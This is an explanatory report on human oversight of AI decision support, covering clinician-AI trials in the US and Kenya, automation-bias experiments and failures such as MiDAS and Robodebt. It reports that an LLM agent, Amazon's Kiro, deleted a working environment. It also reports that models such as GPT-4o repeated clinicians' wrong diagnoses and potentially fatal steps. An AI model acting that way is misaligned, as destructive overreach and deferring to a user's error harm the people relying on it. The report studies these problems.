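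Review can still be worthwhile if the errors it introduces matter less than the ones it corrects, for example if it prevents 20 missed cases of sepsis but causes 28.5 unnecessary blood tests.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which people did two tasks with advice from an AI system that was right 73% of the time on each. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. When identifying birds in photographs, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either people or the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI's advice on it.

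Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, set out formal conditions for synergy, where a person and an AI together decide better than either would alone. The pair does better than the AI when the person corrects more of the AI's errors than they introduce, and better than the person when the AI's advice corrects more of the person's errors than it causes. Both conditions depend on which cases each party gets wrong. If a doctor and a system always fail on the same patients, neither can correct the other, however accurate they are overall.

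In seven sets of clinical data, Campagner and colleagues also found what they call a "dominance trap". When the AI was much more accurate than the clinicians, the clinicians could stop correcting it, and synergy disappeared. Patients may still be better off with a doctor who follows an excellent system than with one who often overrules it, but a doctor who stops correcting the system is no longer much of a safeguard against its errors.

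### Physicians with an LLM

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an early trial that is now mostly of historical interest, because it used GPT-4 at the end of 2023. Fifty US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All could use their usual reference works, and half could also use GPT-4. The physicians earned points for three plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

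Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. That comparison was not quite even, because the researchers had carefully refined the instructions they gave the model, while the physicians wrote their own. The model's score also came from only three runs through six cases. Still, the result suggested that access to a system that diagnoses better than physicians do might not improve their diagnoses much.

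Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tried to fix this by changing how physicians and the model worked together. They used the same cases and scoring with 70 physicians, and customised a GPT-4 system to compare its own analysis with the physician's. The system listed where the two agreed and disagreed and commented on each diagnosis. The physician could then discuss the case with it.

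The researchers randomly assigned sessions of up to five physicians to use the AI as either a first or a second opinion. Physicians in the first-opinion sessions saw the AI's analysis before answering the questions. Those in the second-opinion sessions answered before seeing the analysis, then kept or revised their answers.

| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources only | 75% |
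| Physicians with AI as second opinion | 82% |
| Physicians with AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Physicians did better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw its opinion first or second. Neither group beat the AI alone, although those differences could be due to chance. The difference between the two groups could also be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher than those who saw it second.

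The study had no separate group working without AI. The 75% is the second-opinion physicians' score before they saw the AI's analysis. Looking at a case twice might have raised their scores a little even without AI, so the improvement to 82% may not be entirely due to the AI.

The system often failed to give an independent second opinion. Physicians pasted their answers into it along with the case, and it tended to repeat their ideas despite instructions to analyse the case separately. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's own list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them beforehand, and 3% of the time when it had not. A hospital could avoid this by having the system complete its analysis before it receives the physician's answers.

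Showing the AI's opinion first has the opposite danger, that physicians will defer to it, and this trial could not measure that well. If the AI scores 87% and the physician 75%, a physician who copies the AI will appear to work well with it. The scores cannot separate good judgment from deference, even though the two lead to very different results when the AI is wrong, as in the experiments with planted errors covered in the next section. In the second-opinion group, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the physician saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12, so the advice did some harm even in this group.

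Bokov and colleagues cite a separate trial in which GPT-4 helped physicians score higher on treatment decisions, though they took longer. They also cite reviews from 2026 which found that clinicians diagnose better on average with LLMs than without them, but that many of the studies had a high risk of bias. It is fairly safe to conclude that a good LLM now helps physicians with written cases. Whether it helps patients is a separate question, and the best evidence on that comes from Kenya.

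### Fewer errors in Nairobi

Penda Health runs a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years, do a supervised internship and then treat conditions ranging from infants' fevers to high blood pressure. In 2024 Penda gave the officers an LLM they could consult by clicking a button, but they used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored good advice. So Penda rebuilt the tool, called AI Consult, to run in the background.

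Each time an officer finishes part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the new version checks it. A green mark means no concerns, and a yellow mark means there is advice, which the officer can open or ignore. A red alert covers the screen. The officer must acknowledge it before continuing but can keep the original decision.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39,849 visits to 15 of the clinics, where Penda had given the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians. Physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which had used AI. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14.

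This result also depended on how Penda encouraged clinicians to use the tool. During the first month, clinicians with AI Consult left red alerts unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as colleagues whose alerts were hidden. Penda then appointed enthusiastic colleagues as coaches, discussed real cases in training and showed each clinician how they ranked against the others. The share of visits with unresolved alerts fell to 20%, while it stayed at 40% in the other group. The reduction in treatment errors rose from 4% in the first month to 13%.

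Clinicians also seem to have learned from the tool. The share of visits that triggered a red alert at the first check fell from 45% to 35% in the group that could see the alerts, but did not fall in the group that could not. This is the kind of learning Berger and colleagues hope for, although the clinicians were learning what the AI would flag, which is not always a mistake.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. The raters judged the written record, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller records, so some of the apparent improvement may be in the records rather than the care. Two raters who assessed the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study and helped analyse it. Visits with the tool also took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

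Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. About 60% of patients did not answer the follow-up call. Patients' reports can also be a poor guide to the quality of care. Those who received inappropriate drugs were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones, perhaps because they had expected a prescription.

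### A trial that followed the patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that began at Penda's 16 clinics four days after that study ended, with health as its main measure. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Staff who did not know which officers had the tool phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. A panel of Kenyan family physicians then decided whether the treatment had failed, for example because the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency care or had received the wrong drug.

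The records improved again with AI. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating from the panel were about 70% higher for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. Spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 it cost to run the LLM. The panel linked none of the 27 hospital admissions and 6 deaths to the tool.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). Dividing the odds of failure with AI by the odds without it gives an odds ratio of about 1.08, which means the odds were about 8% higher with AI. After adjustment, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which means the odds were 23% lower with AI.

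These can both be correct because the two groups were spread differently across the clinics. The researchers randomised officers rather than patients, so the mix at each clinic depended on who worked there and how many patients they saw. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI and 401 saw one without. At Pipeline, 90 saw an officer with AI and 585 saw one without. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the group with more of its patients there will look worse. The table illustrates this with two invented clinics.

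| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both together | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) |

AI does better at each clinic but worse overall because most of its patients attended the clinic where failure is common. The adjusted figure corrects for this by accounting for the usual failure rate of each clinic and each officer. The officer adjustment also keeps one busy officer with many failures from dominating the result.

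The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide, but it isn't evidence that AI Consult prevents treatment failure. Its confidence interval includes no effect and even a small harm. The researchers put the likely effect at between 13 fewer failures and 1 more for every 1,000 patients. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI, but this is limited evidence because each clinic had only about 12 failures, and the statistical model pulls such uncertain estimates towards the overall average.

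The trial could have missed a real benefit. The researchers had planned it to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, which would be a large effect for advice to have. One of them, Alastair Denniston, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that outcomes are hard to change because many primary care patients get better whatever the clinician does. Detecting a modest effect on admissions and deaths might take more than 100,000 patients. Some officers in the group without AI had also probably used the tool in the earlier study, and if they kept what they learned from it, the difference between the groups would shrink.

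### Good advice that clinicians did not follow

The result may also have been weak because officers often did not follow the tool's advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 49.4% of them definitely safe and appropriate, 42.4% mostly so, and only 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Yet officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought their response was unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

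This looks like under-reliance, which means rejecting correct advice. Staff have a reason to ignore sepsis alerts, since most are false, but these officers ignored advice that was mostly good. The trial also did not use the extra incentives that Penda used in the earlier study to get clinicians to act on red alerts.

But advice can be safe and appropriate without being important. In Penda's earlier survey, clinicians complained that the tool exaggerated simple conditions, recommended drugs that were not available locally, and objected to injections for patients who could not keep tablets down. An officer who follows the important half of an alert and skips the rest counts as having partly followed it. The panel also judged from the records, while the officer had seen the patient. These points probably explain some of the gap, but they are unlikely to explain a figure as high as 71.6%.

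Ignoring an alert can have serious consequences. Korom and colleagues describe an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen who died after a visit in the first month of their study. AI Consult had produced several red alerts that recommended checking the child's breathing and giving oxygen. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because alerts did not yet appear reliably on the screen. In the group without the tool, a young adult with chest pain died after the system had generated alerts, hidden from the clinician, that recommended examining the heart and lungs more closely.

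### Would the AI do better alone?

If physicians lower the accuracy of a better system, why should they have the last word? In August 2026 the health policy expert Ezekiel Emanuel, the investor Vinod Khosla and two co-authors argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that AI alone may soon provide better care than physicians with AI. They limit their claim to mental tasks such as diagnosing, choosing tests and prescribing. According to Khosla Ventures' *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, they were disputing the physician Robert Wachter's prediction that care from AI alone will be medicine's "economy class".

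epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) summarises their case, which relies on the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and on GPT-4's score of 92% against 76% for physicians who used it. They make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. That fits the finding that people add most where they are at least as good as the AI. Two of the four authors have a commercial interest in the conclusion: one runs a company that operates AI clinics, and another has invested in that company and in OpenAI.

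The American Medical Association disagrees. Its chief executive, John Whyte, asks in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) whether anyone with chest pain would really want an LLM to treat them in an emergency room. Many people would not, but their reluctance does not show that they would be safer with a physician who overrules the LLM.

Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, raises a stronger objection. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, he points out that most of the evidence for AI's superiority comes from tests of separate tasks, often with simulated patients. This matters because, in the Kenyan trial, diagnoses and treatment plans improved on paper without a clear improvement in patients' health.

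Emanuel and his co-authors are right that human review can make good advice worse. The evidence supports this for written cases, but not yet for whole visits. In Kenya, the AI worked from symptoms and measurements that an officer had collected, and no group of patients received its recommendations without an officer's judgment. A fair test would add such a group, with staff to examine the patients and carry out the treatment, and compare the health of all three groups.

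## When the system is wrong, do people notice?

A clinician who can overrule a system protects patients from its mistakes only if she notices them. Automation bias makes her less likely to notice. This is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to assume nothing is wrong when it gives no warning, despite evidence to the contrary. Experiments have found this bias in both students and experienced doctors, but its harm is harder to measure because some people who follow wrong advice would have made the same mistake without the advice.

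### Two kinds of error from the cockpit

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. By the 1990s, computers in airliners were flying the plane, planning fuel-efficient routes and diagnosing faults. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, describe how pilots could come to use a computer's cues as a shortcut instead of looking carefully for information themselves. This leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it. For example, a nurse might call for antibiotics because of a sepsis banner, although the patient's fever began with a new drug. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a nurse walks past a patient with sepsis because there is no banner.

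In *Automation*, Skitka measured both kinds of error in an experiment for NASA. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights, during which 100 events required them to press a button, for example when a gauge moved into the red. Half of the students had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges never were. The aid failed to announce six of the events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid gave a wrong instruction for six other events, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions.

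The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when it was right 94% of the time. They still followed most of its wrong instructions, so knowing that a system makes mistakes is not enough to catch them.

Even so, students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.68 for those without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled properly and about 6 fewer on the other 12. At those rates, the aid would have stopped being useful if it had been wrong on about one event in five, though students might then have trusted it less.

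### Why rare errors are the hardest to catch

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies and links automation bias to trust, mental overload and how hard it is to check the machine's output. It also notes that the more accurate a system is, the more people trust it and the less likely they are to examine its output critically.

This is partly a sensible response to how rarely checking finds an error. Suppose a doctor needs two minutes to check a recommendation properly and always spots a mistake when she does. If the system is wrong one time in ten, she finds an error for every 20 minutes of checking. If it is wrong one time in 500, she finds one for about every 17 hours. Other patients wait during those hours, and she gets almost no practice at recognising the system's mistakes.

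Patients can still be better off with the more accurate system. If it makes two errors in 1,000 recommendations and the reviewer misses both, that is still fewer than the 40 left when a less accurate system makes 100 errors and the reviewer catches 60. But an organisation that describes its reviewer as a safeguard is promising those two patients protection that the reviewer probably can't provide.

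Omissions are even harder to catch, because there is no alert to check. To find the patients a sepsis alert has missed, nurses would have to keep examining those it doesn't flag, which is much of the work the alert was meant to save. Medical experiments have mostly tested wrong advice rather than missing advice, so there is less evidence on omissions.

### Planting errors in medical advice

The largest effects come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, considers it the clearest estimate. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating of how suspicious the image was. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly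 when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

Experience helped, but the most experienced readers still misread more than half of the affected images. The comparison is between right and wrong suggestions, so it does not show how many of these images the radiologists would have misread without a suggestion.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 US hospital clinicians to work out why patients in written cases could not breathe properly. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Advice from an ordinary AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while advice from a deliberately biased model, for example one that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11.3 points.

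LLMs might be more persuasive than those models, because they write fluently and give reasons. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate an LLM's output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three cases. About 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

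Physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. These figures cover all six cases, so if the errors did not lower scores on the other three, they lowered scores on the affected cases by about 28 points.

KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), which announces a talk on the research, describes the 14 points as a fall relative to physicians without assistance. But the protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, has only two groups, and both had access to the LLM. Part of the gap is therefore help that the group shown errors didn't get, rather than harm from those errors. A physician who missed a diagnosis after reading bad advice widens the gap even if they would also have missed it alone. The trial shows that training does not make physicians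 immune to wrong advice, but it doesn't measure how much worse they did than they would have without AI.

### Would they have been wrong anyway?

To tell whether a wrong system made someone's decision worse or just failed to improve it, researchers need to know what the same person would have decided alone. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight pathologists read 658 cases twice, once with AI software and once without, in random order and at least four weeks apart. Their accuracy was 83.2% without the software and 91.7% with it.

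The software was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 readings that pathologists made with its help, and in 93 of those the final diagnosis matched its mistake. Only 12 of the 93 came from pathologists who got the case right when working alone. In the other 81, the same pathologist also got the case wrong alone, so the 93 matches don't all show pathologists giving in to the software.

That number is small partly because the pathologists would have been right without the software in at most 39 of the 120 readings: the 12 that changed, 26 in which the final diagnosis was correct, and one in which it was wrong in some other way. So the software misled them in at least 31% of the readings where it was wrong and they would have been right. This estimate is rough because all eight pathologists read every case, so the 120 readings come from only about 15 cases, and because answers can change between two readings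 by chance.

Pathologists made the opposite mistake much more often. They got more than 400 readings wrong while using the software, and its prediction was right in over 300 of those.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, found a similar pattern with an LLM. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. After each answer, they saw the answer chosen by an LLM system called CORA, along with passages it had retrieved from guidelines or a textbook, and could then change their own. CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model well behind the best ones, because the researchers wanted a model that a clinic could run on its own computers.

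| | Skin disease questions (Chanda and colleagues) | Lung pathology (Guo and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions made with the system | 736 | 5,264 |
| Accuracy alone | 70.8% | 83.2% |
| Accuracy with the system | 82.6% | 91.7% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 110 | 477 |
| Right answers lost | 23 | 32 |
| Right answers given up for the system's wrong one | 17 of 48 | 12 of at most 39 |

Some of the gain in the first column may come from just looking at a question twice, since nobody reconsidered an answer without seeing CORA's. Even allowing for this, both systems led people to correct far more wrong answers than they led people to abandon right ones, which is a good reason to use them. But people who would have been right on their own accepted about a third of the systems' mistakes. A hospital should not rely on a doctor who misses that many mistakes to catch them.

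Published rates of automation bias vary widely because researchers divide by different totals, so the figures below do not contradict one another. The 17 answers that physicians gave up in favour of CORA's mistakes are 35% of the decisions in which this could have happened, but only 2% of all decisions. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of about 7% among 28 pathology experts and cites earlier medical studies with rates between 6% and 11%.

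To study a less obvious effect, Rosbach and colleagues also had their experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate beside each image. A person can follow numerical advice partway. A common measure of this is the weight of advice, (F − I)/(A − I), where I is the person's initial estimate, A the advice and F the final estimate. A pathologist who starts at 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5.

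In a statistical model of the experts' answers, the AI's figure counted for nearly as much as their own first estimate. A weight of about one half is reasonable if the adviser is independent and roughly as accurate as the person, but wrong advice then moves a good estimate halfway towards the mistake. Overall, the AI improved the experts' accuracy. Under time pressure, they did not abandon correct estimates more often, but they made larger errors when they did. Experts who were more experienced, or more confident when working alone, relied on the AI less.

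### Wrong answers with convincing sources

Designers often add citations to an LLM's answers so that users can check them. To test how physicians used these citations, Chanda and colleagues asked them to judge whether each passage supported CORA's answer, regardless of whether they thought the answer was right.

When CORA was wrong and a physician had initially been right, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases where no passage seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 where at least one did. Physicians who had initially been wrong also switched to CORA's correct answer more often when a passage seemed to support it (77% of cases, compared with 34% when none did).

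It would be unfair to blame this on carelessness, because trusting an answer with sources is a good rule. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions for which most physicians found a supporting passage, and on 65.8% of the others. The rule fails when a passage is about the right disease or drug but does not establish the answer, and physicians did not reliably spot the difference. If someone uses this rule to filter out CORA's mistakes, the ones they miss will be those with the most convincing sources.

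The study can't prove that the citations caused physicians to change their answers. It didn't assign good and bad citations at random, and physicians rated them after seeing the answer, so those already persuaded by it may have been more willing to see support. With only 23 cases, the true share who would keep a right answer could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 53%. Doctors in a busy clinic would probably check less than these physicians, who had to rate every passage and saw the relevant sentences highlighted by the software.

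### Do overseers correct discrimination?

A biased recommendation differs from a wrong diagnosis because the person reviewing it may share the bias. EU law relies partly on human oversight to stop AI from discriminating. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, tested this safeguard with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan, either alone or with an AI's grades for both applicants.

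One version of the AI took gender and nationality into account, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The other ignored both. The researchers told participants which version they had, and warned those with the first version that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, participants followed the fair and discriminatory versions equally often. Those without AI tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair version and became a preference for men with the discriminatory one. The discriminatory version also led participants to choose fewer Italians, while the fair version did not reduce bias by nationality.

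Gaudeul and colleagues see this as distrust of algorithms mixed with people's own tastes, not as automation bias. Even when the AI gave one applicant a much better grade, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and their own preferences affected their choices as much as they did without AI. The interpretation is reasonable given how weakly participants followed the advice. But rejecting advice often does not protect against discrimination if people reject fair and unfair advice at the same rate, and even a slight push against women adds up over thousands of applications.

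The payments may also have discouraged participants from correcting the bias. They earned more if the applicant they chose did well at a task or repaid more money, and the discriminatory version predicted this better. Real employers can create the same conflict. In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

### Clinicians can mislead the AI

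Clinicians can also influence the AI. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, GPT-4 tended to repeat the diagnoses of the physicians it was supposed to check. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured how much damage this can do, using 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and eight models in 21 configurations. Each model first diagnosed the case alone. It then received the case again with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, and an instruction to do its own analysis.

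When an expert clinician's list contained the right diagnosis, the models included it 20.4 percentage points more often than they had alone, though some of this gain was copying. When the list left it out, the models included it 5.4 points less often on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o but almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro. For GPT-5, it was 10.4 points when the model answered without reasoning first, and between 1.7 and 4.4 points at higher reasoning settings.

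The misleading clinicians also proposed harmful next steps, which other clinicians had graded by severity. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the potentially fatal steps, and Gemini 3 Pro at its high setting repeated 11.1%. Better models are harder to mislead, but when a clinician kept arguing for a wrong diagnosis, even some of the resistant models accepted it. Others kept their original answer whatever the clinician said, which is unhelpful when the clinician is right.

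An LLM's agreement is therefore weak evidence if the prompt included the doctor's opinion. The second display in the pump example similarly added no information, because it was wired to the same probe as the first. A doctor who suspects pneumonia, types that into the prompt and gets pneumonia back may feel more certain without having learned anything. Lopez and colleagues did not test whether this makes doctors more confident in their mistakes, but the experiments with planted errors make it likely that some would be.

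### Do people lose the skill to check?

A person looking for mistakes needs enough skill to recognise them. Relying on a system can erode that skill, which is called deskilling, and aviation again provided an early warning. Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots’ Performance* (2014) reports a study in which pilots who relied too much on automation could lose the critical thinking they needed in unexpected situations. Stephen Casner, a NASA psychologist, and his colleagues found that pilots still flew fairly well by hand but had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display. Those tasks are closer to the work that a decision support system takes over from a doctor.

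The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark possible polyps on the screen. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI. The fall was statistically significant, and it remained after adjustment for differences between the patients.

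But the study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software, so other changes that winter could have contributed. The workload, for example, rose from 795 colonoscopies to 1,382, counting those done with and without AI, and doctors who are tired or in a hurry find fewer adenomas.

Another reason to doubt deskilling is that even when doctors used the AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, which is below the rate before its introduction. Deskilling could explain this only if the loss of skill outweighed the software's help. A heavier workload or healthier patients would lower detection rates both with and without the AI. Three months is also a short time for doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose a skill. They may instead have become less watchful when working without the software, a habit that might be quicker to reverse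 than a lost skill.

So the study gives good reason to look for deskilling, but it doesn't reliably measure how much there is. A stronger test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then compare how the two groups perform without it. Trainees would need a separate test, because someone who learns with the software from the start may never acquire the skill that an older colleague could lose.

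If the software is always available and finds more adenomas than doctors do alone, patients may lose little when their doctor's unaided skill declines. They lose more if the software breaks down for a day, or if the hospital relies on the doctor to notice what the software misses.

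## What has gone wrong when organisations automated decisions?

The largest documented failures came from simple programs. In Michigan and Australia, software that did little more than compare records and divide one number by another generated notices telling hundreds of thousands of people that they owed money. Other systems used scores learned from past records, and in some cases a person formally made every decision. The table shows how each system worked and how much happened before anyone judged the individual case.

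| System | Method | What happened before a person judged the case |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS (unemployment benefits, Michigan) | Fixed rules | In over 20,000 cases, a fraud finding and a penalty |
| Robodebt (welfare, Australia) | Fixed arithmetic | A debt notice |
| Risk classification model (childcare benefits, Netherlands) | Learned risk score | Suspension of payments |
| Smart Check (welfare, Amsterdam) | Learned risk score | A flag, which an employee then checked |
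| nH Predict (health insurance, United States) | Prediction from past patients | Disputed, though a physician makes every denial |
| Lavender (military targets, Israel) | Learned score, according to officers | Disputed |
| Kiro (cloud computing, Amazon) | LLM agent | Deletion of a working environment |

### Two averages that created false debts

Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (2020) puts the contract at more than $47 million and reports that the agency laid off hundreds of employees who had investigated fraud. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the program that replaced them searched for discrepancies in claimants' records, sent questionnaires, decided who had committed fraud and began collecting money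 from their tax refunds and wages.

MiDAS followed logic trees, which are chains of if-then rules, according to the 2023 appeal ruling in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, published on FindLaw. It did not use machine learning. Certain multiple-choice answers on the questionnaire, or failing to return it, led to a finding of fraud. Claimants then had 30 days to contest the finding before it became final.

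Many claimants may never have seen the questions. According to a 2019 ruling published by vLex, the plaintiffs alleged that MiDAS sent questionnaires to online accounts and allowed ten days for a reply. Many of those accounts were dormant because MiDAS examined claims going back six years. An honest person is about as likely as a dishonest one to miss a message in an account they no longer use, so the likelihood ratio of silence is close to 1. The rules treated silence as proof of fraud, when it should hardly have changed the probability.

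The program also had bad evidence. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that a fault in importing data often left the program without the information it needed. Another problem was that it averaged wages over the whole quarter. If a woman earned $6,500 in the first half of a 13-week quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the rest, her wages would average $500 a week, and she would seem to have been working while she claimed.

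Michigan's unemployment agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015. *State review* (Michigan Public, 2016) reports that the system had flagged 53,633 cases of fraud by then, and that the state reviewed some of them and found that 93% of those reviewed were wrong. *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (FOX 17, 2016) reports that a state audit in April 2016 found that the agency needed to tell people more clearly why it had accused them.

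Staff had taken some part in about 28,000 of the cases, but this did not make the fraud findings reliable. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency announced in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) that it had reviewed 14,454 of these cases and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%. Of the reversals, 72% were due to averaged wages. The agency reversed those findings unless an employer supplied weekly wages, which many did not, so some of the people it cleared may have been overpaid. But it had accused them of fraud on evidence that could not establish it.

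The refunds for these reversed cases came to only $722,093, because the agency had often collected nothing. That figure excludes the harm to people who spent months accused of fraud. Michigan also had to spend $78 million to replace the software, according to *UIA Director Dale's letter to the OAG* (Dale, 2023).

Australia made the same mistake with averages on a larger scale. Welfare recipients reported their income every fortnight, while the tax office held annual figures. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* explains that the scheme, known as Robodebt, divided a person's annual income by 26 and compared the result with what they had reported. If the figures differed, it automatically raised a debt.

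A hypothetical student works for half the year at $2,000 a fortnight and claims no benefit. She studies for the other half, earns nothing and receives a $500 benefit each fortnight. Under a simplified rule, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $150 a fortnight.

| Per fortnight | While working | While studying |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Earnings after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
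| Benefit she received | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | Not claimed | $75 |

She reported her income correctly and received what she was owed. But averaging assigns half of her wages to the months when she was studying, so the program calculates that she was overpaid by $425 in each of 13 fortnights and sends her a bill for $5,525.

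*Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation by an expert witness to the royal commission into the scheme, explains that averaging would have been correct for someone who earned the same amount every fortnight. Stable earnings throughout the year are a poor assumption about people who need welfare for part of it. Students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

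The Robodebt scheme sent debt notices to 526,000 people. Some took out loans or used up their pension savings to pay, and the Robodebt royal commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving notices. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based on averaging. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024) summarises the commission's 2023 findings that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the income rules of the Social Security Act.

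### Learned scores in the Netherlands

From 2013 the Dutch tax authorities used a machine-learning model to classify applications for childcare benefits by risk, comparing them with past ones that officials had marked as correct or incorrect. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model gave points for several dozen risk factors. The authorities approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official for review.

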